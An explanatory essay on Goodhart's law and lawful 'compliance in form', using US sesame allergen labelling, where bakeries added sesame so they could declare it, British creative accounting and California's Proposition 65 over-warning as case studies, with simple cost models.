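# Goodhart-style compliance: how firms satisfy disclosure and testing rules without serving their purpose

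## How a firm can satisfy a disclosure rule without serving its purpose

If a law requires bakeries to declare sesame, a bakery that cannot easily keep stray sesame out of its bread may add sesame to the dough and list it on the label. The label is accurate and the bakery has broken no law, but people with sesame allergies, whom legislators meant to protect, have one fewer loaf to choose from.

A law that makes organisations disclose a fact, post a warning, check a customer's age or pass a test has a purpose and a proxy. The purpose is the result lawmakers want, such as fewer allergic reactions, and the proxy is what an inspector can check instead, such as a word on a label. Compliance in form is lawful conduct that satisfies the proxy but does little or nothing for the purpose. It can occur under any such law, from food labelling rules and car exhaust tests to the requirement that some AI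 developers now publish safety documents. It is one instance of what economists call Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its value as a measure once rewards and punishments depend on it.

Legislators usually choose disclosure when a ban would take a product from everyone to protect a few. Sesame, for example, is harmless to most people who eat it, and many chemicals do harm only above some dose. A label leaves the decision to the buyer. It also spares legislators technical questions, such as how to redesign a production line, that the firm understands far better than any ministry. Labels are cheap to inspect, and industry tends to fight them less than bans, which matters when a bill needs votes. Legislators require testing for a more practical reason, because a regulator cannot follow every car on the road but can put cars through the same cycle in a laboratory and compare the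 results.

Disclosure can serve its purpose in two ways. Buyers may choose differently, which requires them to notice the statement, understand it and have an alternative. Or the firm may change the product before any buyer reads the statement, because it would rather reformulate than print something unwelcome. This can work even if few customers read labels, as long as the firm fears that a journalist or competitor will. The sesame bakery also changed its product, but in a way that made the disclosure easy.

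### Where the law comes from

Charles Goodhart, a British economist then at the Bank of England, was writing about targets for the quantity of money, which central banks began to set in the early 1970s to help control inflation. Of the several ways to measure money, each country tended to pick the one that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. In a recollection that a central-banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart allows that the oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74 would have disturbed them anyway, but he was struck that the breakdown seemed worst in the measures that the banks had chosen as targets.

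At a conference in Sydney, Charles Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the conference papers in 1976, traces the first reference to Goodhart's law to his *Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience*. Goodhart describes the line as a humorous throwaway based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. He later added that authorities want to show that they have met the targets they set, so they may ignore it when they see the people they regulate manipulating the results.

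Donald Campbell, an American social psychologist who worked on how to evaluate public programmes, independently arrived at much the same idea. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, thinks Campbell probably got there first. Campbell presented a version of *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) in Hungary in May 1974. His law holds that the more officials use a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the activity it is supposed to monitor.

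Campbell, who called his own evidence mostly anecdotal, described a close parallel to this kind of compliance in Texarkana, on the Texas–Arkansas border. Schools there paid contractors according to how much their pupils' test scores rose, and the contractors taught the answers to particular questions on the final test. The contractors argued that the agreed goal was a higher score on that test and that they had achieved it.

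The best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later, from the British anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. She was writing about the audit of universities in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), and she credited the idea to Keith Hoskin, who had published a similar sentence the year before. Her version is catchier than Goodhart's and also stronger, since it drops his "tend to". Goodhart's weaker version is safer to apply to laws, because some disclosure rules do work.

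### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Goodhart's remark does not explain why the regularity collapses. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) uses G for the regulator's true goal and M for the measure that the regulator can observe. In the paper's basic set-up, the regulator accepts only cases where M reaches some threshold. The paper describes four mechanisms that cause M to diverge from G.

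The regressional variant can occur without anyone misbehaving. M is G plus random noise, so selecting for a high M also selects for lucky noise. If the noise is independent of true quality and varies just as widely, and both follow a bell curve, then on average only half of a high scorer's lead over the average score reflects true quality. A hygiene office that gives prizes to the restaurants with the best inspection scores will reward a few that just had a good day. With bell-curve noise, the damage stays small. But *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if extreme errors are common enough relative to extremes in the goal, then among the highest scores, a higher score goes with a worse result.

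Extremal failure happens when pressure on a measure pushes it beyond the range in which its relationship to the goal was observed. A regulator may find that two-page privacy notices inform customers better than two-line ones, reward length, and end up with sixty-page notices that customers don't read. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, compares the difference between regressional and extremal failure to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. It argues that extremal failure is harder to anticipate because the system's behaviour changes sharply outside the familiar range.

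In the causal variant of Goodhart's law, the regulator's intervention breaks the link between the measure and the goal. Suppose an inspector notices that clean kitchens tend to have a cleaning schedule on the wall, and so requires one in every kitchen. The owners comply, but their kitchens get no cleaner, because a schedule was a sign of a careful owner and didn't cause the cleanliness.

In the adversarial variant, there is another agent with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant call its main form the cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. In the formal version, the regulator attaches an incentive to the measure, M, so the agent pursues M as well as its old goal. The agent looks for a factor that the regulator ignored or assumed to be constant, and changes it to raise M. In the sesame bakery example,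 that factor is the recipe, since the rule makes sense if nobody puts sesame into bread for the sake of the label.

A firm responding to a law falls under the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law. The regressional and causal variants describe mistakes a regulator could make even if every firm complied in good faith. They still matter because an agent with its own goals can trigger any of the other mechanisms. For example, a firm that buries a required warning in sixty pages of text deliberately causes an extremal failure. Manheim therefore gives the designer of a measure two separate tasks, bringing the measure closer to the goal and stopping people from exploiting any remaining gap.

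### Creative compliance, fraud and honest mistakes

Tax advisers have long exploited the gap between a rule's wording and its purpose. Doreen McBarnet, a socio-legal scholar, studied how they do it by interviewing lawyers, accountants and regulators. McBarnet (2001), in *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem*, distinguishes four responses to a tax bill. Some people pay willingly (committed compliance), some complain but pay anyway (capitulative compliance), and some hide the money (non-compliance). People with good enough advisers can also repackage their affairs so that the unwelcome rule no longer covers them. McBarnet calls this creative compliance, which follows the letter of the law but defeats the policy behind it.

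One of her cases is itself a disclosure rule. British company law required a parent company to include its subsidiaries' debts and losses in the group accounts. The Companies Act 1985 counted company B as a subsidiary of company A if A owned more than half of B's equity or controlled the composition of B's board. Advisers therefore built what accountants came to call the orphan subsidiary. In a simple version:

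- A held half of B's shares and A's bank held the other half, so A did not own more than half.
- A and the bank each appointed half the directors, so A did not control who sat on the board.
- A's directors had two votes each and the bank's had one, so A won every vote.

B could then borrow heavily without the debt showing in A's accounts. According to McBarnet, household-name companies routinely used devices like this in the 1980s.

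Parliament replaced the definition in 1989 with a much broader one that depended on whether the parent actually exercised control. Companies responded by setting up joint ventures split exactly in half and claiming that neither partner had control. Financial firms also avoided payroll contributions by paying bonuses in shares, which were exempt. When the government extended the charge to anything traded on a recognised exchange, the firms paid bonuses in fine wine instead. McBarnet concludes that precise rules serve as "recipes for avoidance", but her evidence suggests that vague rules are not much better. A British accounting standard that required companies to report the substance of their transactions took nine years and four drafts to produce. Companies demanded guidance on it, and some then treated the worked examples as new rules to work around. By 2001 the enforcement panel had used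 the standard once, against a small company.

Compliance in form is slightly broader than creative compliance because it doesn't require ingenuity. For example, a website can comply in form with an age-check rule by asking for a birth date and not verifying the answer.

A bakery that adds sesame and lists it on the label complies in form, which is different from fraud, neglect or honest error. A bakery that prints "sesame-free" on bread it knows contains sesame commits fraud, because it satisfies the rule with a false statement. One that uses sesame but keeps its old labels because it expects nobody to check is non-compliant. If a supplier changes a recipe without telling the bakery and the label turns out wrong, the bakery has made an honest mistake. More inspectors and bigger fines will deter the fraud and the neglect, and may make careless firms more careful. They won't deter the bakery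 that lists its sesame, because it would pass an inspection. McBarnet makes the same point about tax, where an agency cannot impose sanctions until it has defeated the claim that the taxpayer complied.

The line between this kind of compliance and fraud is not perfectly clear. A device's legality is just a claim until a court rules on it, and the claim often succeeds only because nobody contests it. Even a scheme that loses in court is seldom called fraud, and McBarnet has described this protection as a kind of "fraud insurance". She also quotes the Australian tax commissioner's complaint that some aggressive tax arrangements were "edging to the fraudulent".

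A firm can also escape a rule in a way that serves the rule's purpose. A manufacturer that removes a hazardous solvent to avoid printing a warning has done just what the legislators hoped for. In *Good Faith and Law Evasion*, the legal scholar Samuel Buell distinguishes evasion from deterrence by looking at the new conduct. If it offends against the law's aim as much as the old conduct did, the law has failed; otherwise, the law has deterred. The test is good when the aim is clear, but many statutes are bargains between people who wanted different things, and Manheim warns that when goals conflict, there may be no measure that tracks all of them.

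### What the firm compares

In a simple model, a firm that faces a disclosure rule can fix the underlying problem, comply in form, or ignore the rule. Fixing the problem costs F. Complying in form costs D + S, where D is the direct cost, such as new labels, and S is the sales or reputation that the firm loses by disclosing. Ignoring the rule has an expected cost of pL, where p is the chance that the authorities catch the firm and L is the penalty if they do. The firm chooses the cheapest option.

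In a hypothetical example, a company makes a floor cleaner with a solvent that must carry a warning. Removing the solvent would cost $400,000 a year and printing the warning $20,000. The penalty for leaving the warning off is $5 million, and the company would have a 10% chance of being caught in any year.

| Invented case | F | D + S | pL | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few buyers mind the warning | $400,000 | $20,000 + $100,000 = $120,000 | $500,000 | Print the warning |
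| Many buyers mind it | $400,000 | $20,000 + $600,000 = $620,000 | $500,000 | Remove the solvent |
| Many buyers mind it, and the chance of getting caught halves | $400,000 | $20,000 + $600,000 = $620,000 | $250,000 | Ignore the rule |

Only S differs between the first two rows, and that difference reverses the company's choice. When S is below F − D, or $380,000, the company prints the warning and keeps the solvent. The last row shows that making a disclosure more damaging also makes breaking the rule more attractive. Without enough enforcement, the company omits the warning instead of removing the solvent.

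S also partly indicates whether the disclosure does any good by itself. The $100,000 in the first row is profit lost because some buyers read the warning and went elsewhere, which is the first of the two routes. Those buyers may have been wrong to worry, but they did use the information. Compliance is most clearly in form only when S is close to zero, so that the firm prints the words and nothing else happens. This can happen because nobody reads the statement, or because every rival product carries the same one and buyers gain nothing by switching. With tests, S is often near zero from the start because a pass reveals nothing embarrassing, so the firm only weighs the cost of fixing the problem against the cost of passing.

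The model assumes that all firms are equally willing to practise creative compliance, whereas McBarnet argues that it requires a particular attitude, which is to treat the law as "a material to be worked on". Two companies with identical costs could behave differently because their lawyers and accountants have different ideas of what a respectable professional does. McBarnet doubts that changing the law alone will ever end the practice. Her interviews are good evidence that the attitude exists among well-paid advisers, but they do not show how common it is in ordinary businesses such as bakeries.

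The model also assumes that the firm knows what counts as complying. *Constructing Compliance*, a study of game-playing in tax law, questions even the contrast between letter and spirit, because that contrast assumes a shared understanding of what the rules require. If the meaning is unsettled, D + S should include some chance that a court rejects the firm's reading. This uncertainty can help the regulator. David Tweedie, who chaired Britain's Accounting Standards Board, compared his board to a cross-eyed javelin thrower, unlikely to win but able to keep the crowd alert. But McBarnet notes that people soon stop fearing a power that is never used.

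Finally, some managers want to serve the rule's purpose and will pay F even when D + S is cheaper. But good intentions don't always keep them on track, since Manheim describes managers who forget that a measure is an imperfect stand-in for the goal and come to treat it as the goal itself. A compliance officer who makes this mistake can file every form on time and sincerely believe that the product is now safe.

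## Sesame: adding the allergen in order to declare it

Several large American bakeries and restaurant chains started adding sesame to their dough shortly before 1 January 2023, when a new federal law began requiring food companies to declare sesame as an allergen. The law passed the Senate by unanimous consent and the House by 415 votes to 11, according to the trade publication Food Dive. Robert Califf, who then ran the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), wrote in *An Update on Sesame Allergen Labeling on Food Packages* (2023) that he didn't think anyone had expected the law to leave allergic people with fewer safe products.

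### What the rules require

American law treats an allergen in packaged food differently depending on whether it is in the recipe or got in by accident.

The Food Allergen Labeling and Consumer Protection Act of 2004 requires companies to declare any major allergen they use as an ingredient, even a little in a spice mix. The law originally listed eight: milk, eggs, fish, crustacean shellfish, tree nuts, wheat, peanuts and soybeans. The label must give the allergen's common name in the ingredient list or in a "Contains" statement next to the list.

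Sesame was not among the eight, so a company could put it in a spice mix and print only "spices". *Sesame Becomes Newest Major Food Allergen* (2021), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, reports that the FDA found a quarter of the adverse-event reports involving sesame came from products that did not declare it. Nearly half of those cases needed medical attention. The Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), a consumer group, asked the FDA to add sesame to the list in 2014, and Illinois passed its own sesame labelling law in 2019. President Biden signed the federal law, the Food Allergy Safety, Treatment, Education, and Research (FASTER) Act, on 23 April 2021. It made sesame the ninth major allergen and gave companies until the start of 2023 to prepare (O'Connell, Sylvester and Do, *What Cos. Must Know About New Sesame Allergen Labeling*, 2021).

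A separate set of FDA manufacturing rules, part 117, covers cross-contact, the unintended transfer of an allergen from one food to another. Every plant must follow good manufacturing practice. Most must also write a food safety plan that identifies allergen hazards and sets out controls to prevent them or make them very unlikely, such as cleaning shared equipment between products. Part 117 defines allergens by the same statutory list, so when Congress added sesame to it, manufacturers had to declare sesame as an ingredient and also keep it out of foods not meant to contain it.

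Suppose a bakery makes sesame-topped buns in the morning and plain buns on the same line in the afternoon, and a few seeds end up in the plain ones. The bakery must control this cross-contact rather than list sesame on the label. *Sec. 555.250 Major Food Allergen Labeling and Cross-contact* (2023), a draft FDA guide for the agency's own staff, states that companies should not declare accidental traces in the ingredient list or the "Contains" statement. The bakery may voluntarily print "may contain sesame", but this does not replace cleaning. If the controls are inadequate, the FDA may treat the buns as adulterated even with the warning. The FDA has not set a threshold for any major allergen, so the bakery has no official limit to clean down to.

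Once the bakery puts sesame flour into the plain buns, seeds left on the line no longer matter legally. Cross-contact is by definition unintentional and happens between foods with different allergens, and both kinds of bun now contain sesame. The bakery only has to declare it on the label. That declaration becomes a safe harbour, a method of complying that the law treats as sufficient, so the bakery takes less legal risk than when it was trying to sell buns without sesame.

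### What the bakers did

Pan-O-Gold, a baking company in Minnesota, explained its approach to sesame in April 2022, eight months before companies had to declare the allergen. Dave's Killer Bread, a national brand, used about 0.031% sesame flour. Suppliers to Culver's, a burger chain, used between 0.00009% and 0.031%. Chick-fil-A and Olive Garden also drew news coverage for planning to add small amounts. Packaged-food rules do not cover most restaurant food, but *Unintended Consequences of Allergen Food Labeling* (Kalaitzandonakes, Ridley and Endres, 2025) suggests that the chains' suppliers may have been selling the same bread to grocery shops.

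These amounts are too small to affect the bread. If the percentages are by weight, a 50-gram bun contains about 15 milligrams of sesame at the top of the Culver's range and about 0.045 milligrams at the bottom. A sesame seed weighs around 3 milligrams, so a bun at the bottom of the range contains much less sesame on purpose than one stray seed would have added by accident.

Several companies said that preventing sesame from spreading from one part of a factory to another was too difficult and expensive. This is harder for bakeries than for most manufacturers, because the seeds they scatter on buns fall off and flour gets everywhere. A representative of a food sanitation company compared the new duty to asking bakers to "go to the beach and remove all the sand".

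The tactic predates the FASTER Act. In 2016, five years before Congress passed the Act, Kellogg's planned to add small amounts of peanut flour to several crackers that had never had a peanut ingredient, and angry customers started a petition. Kalaitzandonakes and colleagues also found what they take to be an earlier hint of the tactic in a survey of 59 food manufacturers about the 2004 law. The survey report included a prediction that companies would make more use of allergen labels for "intentionally added allergen-containing ingredients". That phrase could just as well describe companies labelling ingredients they already used, so the Kellogg's case is clearer evidence.

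In the terms of the earlier cost model, S, the profit a firm loses by disclosing, is tiny for most bakeries, because only about 0.23% of consumers are allergic to sesame. Take an invented bakery with shared lines, annual sales of $20 million and a profit of ten cents on the dollar:

- **Add sesame.** If whole households switch brands because one member is allergic, the bakery might lose 1% of its sales, or $20,000 of profit. New labels and the flour cost another $30,000, for a total of $50,000.
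- **Keep sesame out.** Separate lines and extra cleaning cost $400,000 a year. They don't work perfectly, so a 2% chance of a $5 million recall remains, which adds $100,000.
- **Do nothing.** With a 15% chance of the same recall, the expected cost is $750,000.

The bakery would keep sesame out only if declaring it cost more than $470,000 in lost profit, which would mean losing almost a quarter of its sales. Adding sesame is cheaper than better cleaning and also more certain, because a bakery that pays for the cleaning can still face a recall. That remaining risk makes this case worse than the earlier floor cleaner example, where a company that removes the solvent no longer needs a warning.

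### What happened to the labels

News stories can't show how common the practice was. Kalaitzandonakes and colleagues made what they believe is the first systematic count, using a US Department of Agriculture database of branded food that covers about 85% of American food and drink sales. The database keeps successive versions of each product's ingredient list. The researchers took the more than 50,000 products that listed sesame at least once between 2017 and October 2024 and checked whether sesame appeared or disappeared between versions.

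Over 95% of the products listed sesame in every version, so the law seems not to have changed their recipes. Among the rest, the researchers found 240 additions of sesame and 182 removals. Fifty-nine percent of the additions and half of the removals occurred in 2023, which makes it hard to attribute the changes to ordinary recipe development.

Breads and buns made up 69% of the additions but only 30% of the removals. Converted into approximate numbers of products, those percentages give a more mixed picture than the totals:

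| | Sesame added | Sesame removed |
|---|---|---|
| Breads and buns | 166 | 55 |
| All other food | 74 | 127 |
| Total | 240 | 182 |

Additions of sesame outnumbered removals three to one in bread, but removals were well ahead in all other products combined, including snacks, baking mixes and frozen meals. Some of those companies probably removed sesame to avoid declaring it, as supporters of the law had hoped. The contrast fits the cost explanation. A cracker company can eliminate sesame by dropping a minor ingredient, but a bakery that sells sesame buns has seeds in the building whatever it does to its other recipes.

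The type of sesame also suggests that companies added it in order to declare it. Sesame flour accounted for 20% of the additions and 1% of the removals, or roughly 48 products compared with 2. A little flour is unlikely to change how bread tastes or looks, so it is hard to see why else so many companies would have started using it. Seeds were the most common addition, at 66%, but often in very small quantities. American ingredient lists run in descending order of weight, and the only change to the list on one supermarket's own-brand wholewheat loaf was the addition of sesame seeds at the very end, after the vinegar.

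Companies had responded only modestly to the Illinois law of 2019. This may be because Illinois is only one state. Another possible explanation is that a labelling duty alone gives companies no reason to add sesame. The incentive comes from combining that duty with a duty to control traces, which the federal law introduced for sesame. The study can't separate the two explanations.

Between January 2012 and September 2024 the FDA recorded 115 sesame-related recalls by 55 firms, and 46% of them came in 2023. Twenty-six firms recalled products that year, and 14 did in the first nine months of 2024. Before 2023 companies already had to list sesame seeds or flour like any other ingredient, but they could lawfully leave sesame unnamed within a collective term such as "spices", and omitting it did not break the federal allergen rules. The rise in recalls therefore doesn't necessarily mean that bread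 became more dangerous. Each recall protected allergic people by taking a product with undeclared sesame off the shelves, and it also showed other bakers that they could be penalized for a mistake.

The label data have some serious gaps:

- They leave out restaurants, which produced several of the best-known cases.
- They count a little-known loaf and a national brand of hamburger bun as one product each, although the researchers note that many of the changes involved major brands.
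- They omit products that never listed sesame. The 240 additions amount to less than half a percent of the 50,000 products in the study, but an allergic shopper would want to know what share of the previously sesame-free bread they represent, and the study can't answer that.

Sesame may newly appear on a label for three reasons. The company may have added sesame, it may have declared sesame without adding any, as one large bakery did, or the product may have always contained sesame, previously listed only as "spices". In the third case, the new label is what Congress wanted. That explanation is plausible for soups and seasonings, but much less so for a plain loaf that newly lists sesame flour.

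None of this shows whether allergic reactions became rarer. The FDA's figure on undeclared sesame dates from before the law, and nobody seems to have published a comparable one since. Better labels and the removals should have prevented some reactions, but the additions could have caused others among people who did not notice that a familiar bun had changed. Without data on reactions, the direction of the net effect is a matter of judgement, though naming sesame in thousands of products probably did more good than harm.

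### The dispute over whether it is lawful

In 2023 CSPI petitioned the FDA to stop companies from adding sesame to food so they can declare it on the label. It argued that the practice defeats the point of the label and also breaks food-safety rules. Those rules require plants to minimise allergen hazards, and adding sesame to the dough increases the hazard.

The FDA answered on 26 July 2023. It agreed with CSPI that a company can't deal with cross-contact by naming an allergen that isn't in the recipe. But it refused to act against companies that add sesame, because adding and declaring it "is not violative". FARE (2023), a charity for people with food allergies, was "profoundly disappointed". CSPI had already described the practice as a cheaper and more dangerous way around the law. In *FDA misses opportunity to prevent food manufacturers from adding sesame*, it pointed out that most responsible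 manufacturers had prepared by redesigning labels and cleaning up their plants.

The FDA's answer follows fairly naturally from the wording of its rules, since sesame that a baker adds on purpose can't be unintentional cross-contact. CSPI's reading is closer to the rules' purpose, but to apply it the FDA would have to decide why an ingredient is in a recipe. A baker could always claim to have added the sesame for flavour. Inspectors might reasonably reject that claim for a bun with 0.00009% sesame, but they would need a rule to distinguish token amounts from real ingredients, and the labelling law deliberately covers small amounts.

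In May 2023 the lawmakers who wrote the FASTER Act pressed the American Bakers Association to end the practice, according to the Office of Senator Ron Wyden (2023). The association defended its members on grounds of "consumer safety", as Allergic Living reported in *FDA Criticized for Response to Bakers Adding Sesame Allergen* (2023). It argued that bakers can't fully clean away flour and seeds, and that a label certain to be right is safer than one that might be wrong.

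This defence has some merit. A stray seed concentrates the allergen in one spot, so most plain buns from a shared line might contain no sesame while one contains a whole seed, and a laboratory that tested a few buns would probably miss it. Some allergic people who had eaten such buns for years may have been lucky. A "may contain" notice is also much easier to misread than "contains sesame". The United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) observes in *No more going nuts on food allergen labelling* (2026) that companies print "may contain" so widely that some allergic people have stopped paying attention to it.

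But the defence holds only if cleaning can't prevent cross-contact, and the evidence on that conflicts. Experts convened by the FAO and the World Health Organization concluded that good hygiene and manufacturing practice can nearly eliminate cross-contact, but they were describing food production in general, and their conclusion may not hold in a bakery full of seeds. Califf offers more direct evidence. He reported that a number of manufacturers had responded to the FASTER Act by dedicating buildings, areas or equipment to sesame-free production. At least some companies could therefore separate sesame at a price they were willing to pay, though he didn't mention how many of them were bakeries.

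### Sesame on the label but not in the bread

The FDA did act when a company declared sesame without adding it. FDA inspectors visited a Phoenix bakery owned by Bimbo Bakeries USA, which calls itself the country's largest commercial baker, in October 2023, and Kansas officials inspected another in Topeka the following month. In a warning letter of June 2024, *Bimbo Bakeries USA, Inc* (2024), the FDA objected to four Sara Lee loaves whose labels listed sesame although their recipes had none, and to a Brownberry loaf whose label listed walnuts, almonds and hazelnuts that weren't in the recipe. The agency repeated that labelling can't substitute for good manufacturing practice and preventive controls.

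The company replied two weeks later. Its letter, *Response to Warning Letter CMS Case #672140* (2024), is an unusually full first-hand account of how a baker thinks about the problem. After the FASTER Act, Bimbo moved some products to other bakeries and created dedicated lines where it could. Fresh bread has to be baked fairly near its buyers, which limited how far the company could take this. It concluded that even with rigorous cleaning it could not rule out regular and potentially significant traces of sesame in other breads from the same lines. It therefore treats bread differently depending on where it is baked:

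- If a line also makes sesame products, Bimbo adds sesame to the other breads on that line and declares it.
- If the bakery uses sesame only on other lines, Bimbo leaves the recipe alone and prints "Made in a bakery that may also use sesame".
- The Phoenix bread line uses no sesame at all. But other Bimbo bakeries make the same four Sara Lee loaves with sesame, so the Phoenix loaves carry the same declaration.

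Bimbo defended the uniform label by arguing that a traveller who knew the Phoenix loaf as sesame-free might buy the same loaf in another state without checking, and have a reaction. Allergic people are supposed to read the label every time, but in practice many find a safe brand and keep buying it. The company also rejected "may contain sesame" because some allergic customers would accept it as a small risk.

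The danger to the traveller is real, but Bimbo created it by using two recipes for the same loaf. It could print different packaging for different bakeries or sell the sesame-free version under another name, although either would cost money and complicate distribution. The shopping habit Bimbo describes is also an argument against adding sesame, because a customer who stops reading the label on a trusted loaf is in as much danger when the recipe changes at home as when they travel.

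The Phoenix label is false, so it doesn't comply even in form. But it isn't quite fraud, since Bimbo openly explained what it was doing and the error leads allergic people to avoid bread they could probably eat. The company could satisfy the FDA by adding a pinch of sesame flour to the Phoenix dough. The label would then be accurate, and the agency has already accepted that practice, but no allergic customer would be better off.

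Bimbo refused to change its sesame labels. It did correct its tree-nut labels, ABC News reported in *Bakery that makes Sara Lee and Entenmann's pushes back* in October 2024. They now list only hazelnut, which the company said was the only tree nut in the products. The FDA can respond to a company that ignores a warning letter with anything from a recall to criminal charges, but it declined to comment on its plans. Sarah Sorscher, CSPI's director of regulatory affairs, said it was unusual to see such a big company "calling the FDA's bluff".

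### Thresholds as a remedy

FDA policy on added sesame has changed little since then. The agency's final guidance for industry, published in January 2025, confirms that allergens from cross-contact don't belong in the ingredient list, according to Covington's summary, *FDA Finalizes Two Guidance Documents Related to Food Allergens* (2025). The 2023 guide for FDA staff was still a draft in April 2026, according to the agency's list of *Food Allergens/Gluten-Free Guidance Documents*. The *Statement of Policy for Labeling and Preventing Cross-contact of Common Food Allergens* (2005) stays in place until the FDA finalises that guide.

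Congress doesn't appear to have a bill against the practice. In July 2026 the House received a *Food Allergy Safety, Treatment, Education, and Research Act of 2026*, but despite the familiar name it concerns gluten. According to *FASTER Act of 2026 Introduced to Target Hidden Gluten Sources* (2026), the bill would replace wheat on the list of major allergens with a wider category that includes rye, barley and oats.

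The more promising work is on thresholds, amounts of an allergen so small that the great majority of people with that allergy would not react. If the FDA adopted one for sesame, bakeries would have a definite cleaning target and could stop treating every possible trace as a potential recall. The agency held a virtual public meeting on thresholds in February 2026 and took written comments until 19 May. Its *Instructions on How to Submit Comments* (2026) list enforcement decisions, guidance on cross-contact and policy on "may contain" notices among the possible uses of thresholds, but the FDA had not yet decided what to do next. In its comment on the *Virtual public meeting and listening session on food allergen thresholds* (2026), CSPI asked for regulations defining the wording of "may contain" notices and requiring companies to base them on a risk assessment.

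International bodies have moved faster. On 7 July 2026 the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets international food standards, adopted guidelines on "may contain" labels (FAO, *Global food safety standards body Codex agrees on new guidance*, 2026). Under these guidelines, a company should first control cross-contact as well as it can, then assess what is left, and print the warning only if people could still be exposed to more than the threshold amount. *The End of "May Contain" Confusion?* (Bloom, 2026) reports similar proposals that an international panel made in October. Codex guidelines don't bind the United States, though they carry weight in trade disputes.

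A threshold would not protect everyone, because some people react to extremely small amounts. Kalaitzandonakes and colleagues warn that food companies often find thresholds very expensive to meet, as happened with limits on genetically modified ingredients. Seeds are particularly difficult because a whole seed can end up in a bun even when the average amount on the production line is low.

A threshold for sesame traces might not stop bakers from adding sesame. If the threshold cut a hypothetical bakery's cost of keeping sesame out from $500,000 to $200,000 a year, adding it for $50,000 would still be the cheapest choice. The bakeries most likely to stop are those whose traces are already below the limit, since they could leave sesame out of the dough without paying for new production lines. To get bakeries with seeds all over their equipment to stop, the FDA would also have to make adding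 sesame less attractive, but so far it regards the practice as lawful.

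## California's chemical warnings: warning about everything, and removing the chemical

In November 1986 Californians voted by about two to one for Proposition 65, which makes businesses warn people before exposing them to chemicals that cause cancer or reproductive harm. David Roe, an environmental lawyer and the law's main drafter, expected companies to clean up their products to avoid having to "fess up". He told the Los Angeles Times that he regards every warning as a failure (*You see the warnings everywhere. But does Prop. 65 really protect you?*, 2020). The newspaper's investigation found warnings at Disneyland, in parking garages and on potted plants. But there is also good evidence that many companies removed the chemical, as Roe wanted.

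### Who has to warn, and when

California keeps a list of about 900 chemicals. It lists some because another official body has already judged them harmful, and others after a review by its own expert committees. The official phrase "known to the State of California" covers many chemicals that scientists have proved to cause disease only in animals, according to *The Hidden Success of a Conspicuous Law* (Polsky and Schwarzman, 2020). A year after the state lists a chemical, businesses with ten or more employees must give a "clear and reasonable warning" before knowingly exposing anyone in California to it.

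The duty to warn depends on how much of the chemical a person is exposed to. For a carcinogen, a business must warn if a lifetime of exposure at that level would cause more than one extra case of cancer per 100,000 people. For a chemical that harms reproduction, the threshold is a thousandth of the dose that has no observable effect. If the dose with no observable effect is 50 milligrams a day, a business must warn above 0.05 milligrams a day.

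The Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment (OEHHA), the state agency that runs the programme, has converted these standards into daily doses for about 300 chemicals. Manufacturers know what is in their products, but they still have to work out how much of a chemical customers take in. When enforcers accused fishing-lure makers of exposing anglers to phthalates, chemicals that soften plastic, the industry hired a toxicologist. He found that licence holders fish 18.3 times a year for six hours at a time, then estimated how often they touch the lure and put their fingers near their mouths. The resulting settlement cost $90,000 and gave the companies a limit they could use.

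In court, the business has to prove that the exposure is below the threshold. The penalty is up to $2,500 a day for each violation. The state Attorney General and some local prosecutors can sue, and so can any member of the public who gives 60 days' notice, if no public prosecutor has taken up the case. These private enforcers bring most of the cases. They keep a quarter of any penalty and can recover their lawyers' fees.

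### Why a needless warning is cheap

Businesses face a penalty for exposing people without a warning, but nothing comparable for warning about an exposure that doesn't exist.

| | Exposure is above the threshold | Exposure is below it, or there is none |
|---|---|---|
| Business warns | Complies | No penalty |
| Business doesn't warn | Up to $2,500 a day per violation, plus legal fees | Complies, but may have to prove it in court |

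Over-warning means giving a warning where the law requires none, usually to avoid a lawsuit. A business that always warns never has to find out whether the law requires a warning.

One missing warning could in theory cost $912,500 in penalties over a year. Most cases settle for far less. The Los Angeles Times counted 829 settlements in 2018, worth $35 million, or about $42,000 each. Even at that price, warning is usually the cheapest option. Suppose an importer sells 300 kinds of kitchen utensil:

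- **Test everything.** At $500 a product, testing costs $150,000. A clean result would help in court, but it wouldn't stop anyone from suing.
- **Do nothing.** With a one-in-five chance each year of a claim that costs $42,000 to settle and $18,000 in lawyers' fees, the expected cost is $12,000.
- **Put a warning on everything.** The stickers cost $3,000, so this is the best choice unless the warning loses the importer more than $9,000 in profit.

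The figures are invented, but real sellers reason in the same way. Vermont Soap, which makes natural soaps, added a warning because of beta-myrcene, a compound in lemongrass and carrots that had caused kidney tumours in male rats force-fed large amounts. Its founder said the company couldn't test everything. An online tea seller put a warning on every order to California for the same reason. A claim can also be expensive for a seller that has done nothing wrong. The owner of a one-person hemp business, exempt because of its size, told the newspaper that a claim cost him $5,000 before the enforcer dropped it, and he closed the company.

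The profit a firm loses by adding a warning (S in the earlier cost model) also tends to shrink as warnings spread, because shoppers have fewer unlabelled products to switch to. Each needless warning therefore lowers the cost of adding the next one and makes the necessary warnings less useful.

### The warning that named no chemical

OEHHA publishes model "safe harbour" warnings, and a business that uses one can't lose a lawsuit over its wording. In 2016 the agency revised them so that the standard warning had to name at least one chemical for each type of harm. Businesses objected that the text would not fit on small packages, and OEHHA gave them a short form, which could consist of a warning symbol, the words "WARNING" and "Cancer", and a web address.

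Businesses soon put the short form on washing machines, refrigerators and stoves, which have plenty of room for the long one. OEHHA's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2023), which sets out the case for changing the rule, reports that many businesses were using the short form "prophylactically", because it protected them from lawsuits and didn't require them to identify an exposure. Some warned about chemicals inside a sealed motor that no customer would touch. The office manager of a company that sold pet beds told a customer that nothing in the bed could cause cancer, but that the company believed it had to put the warning on everything.

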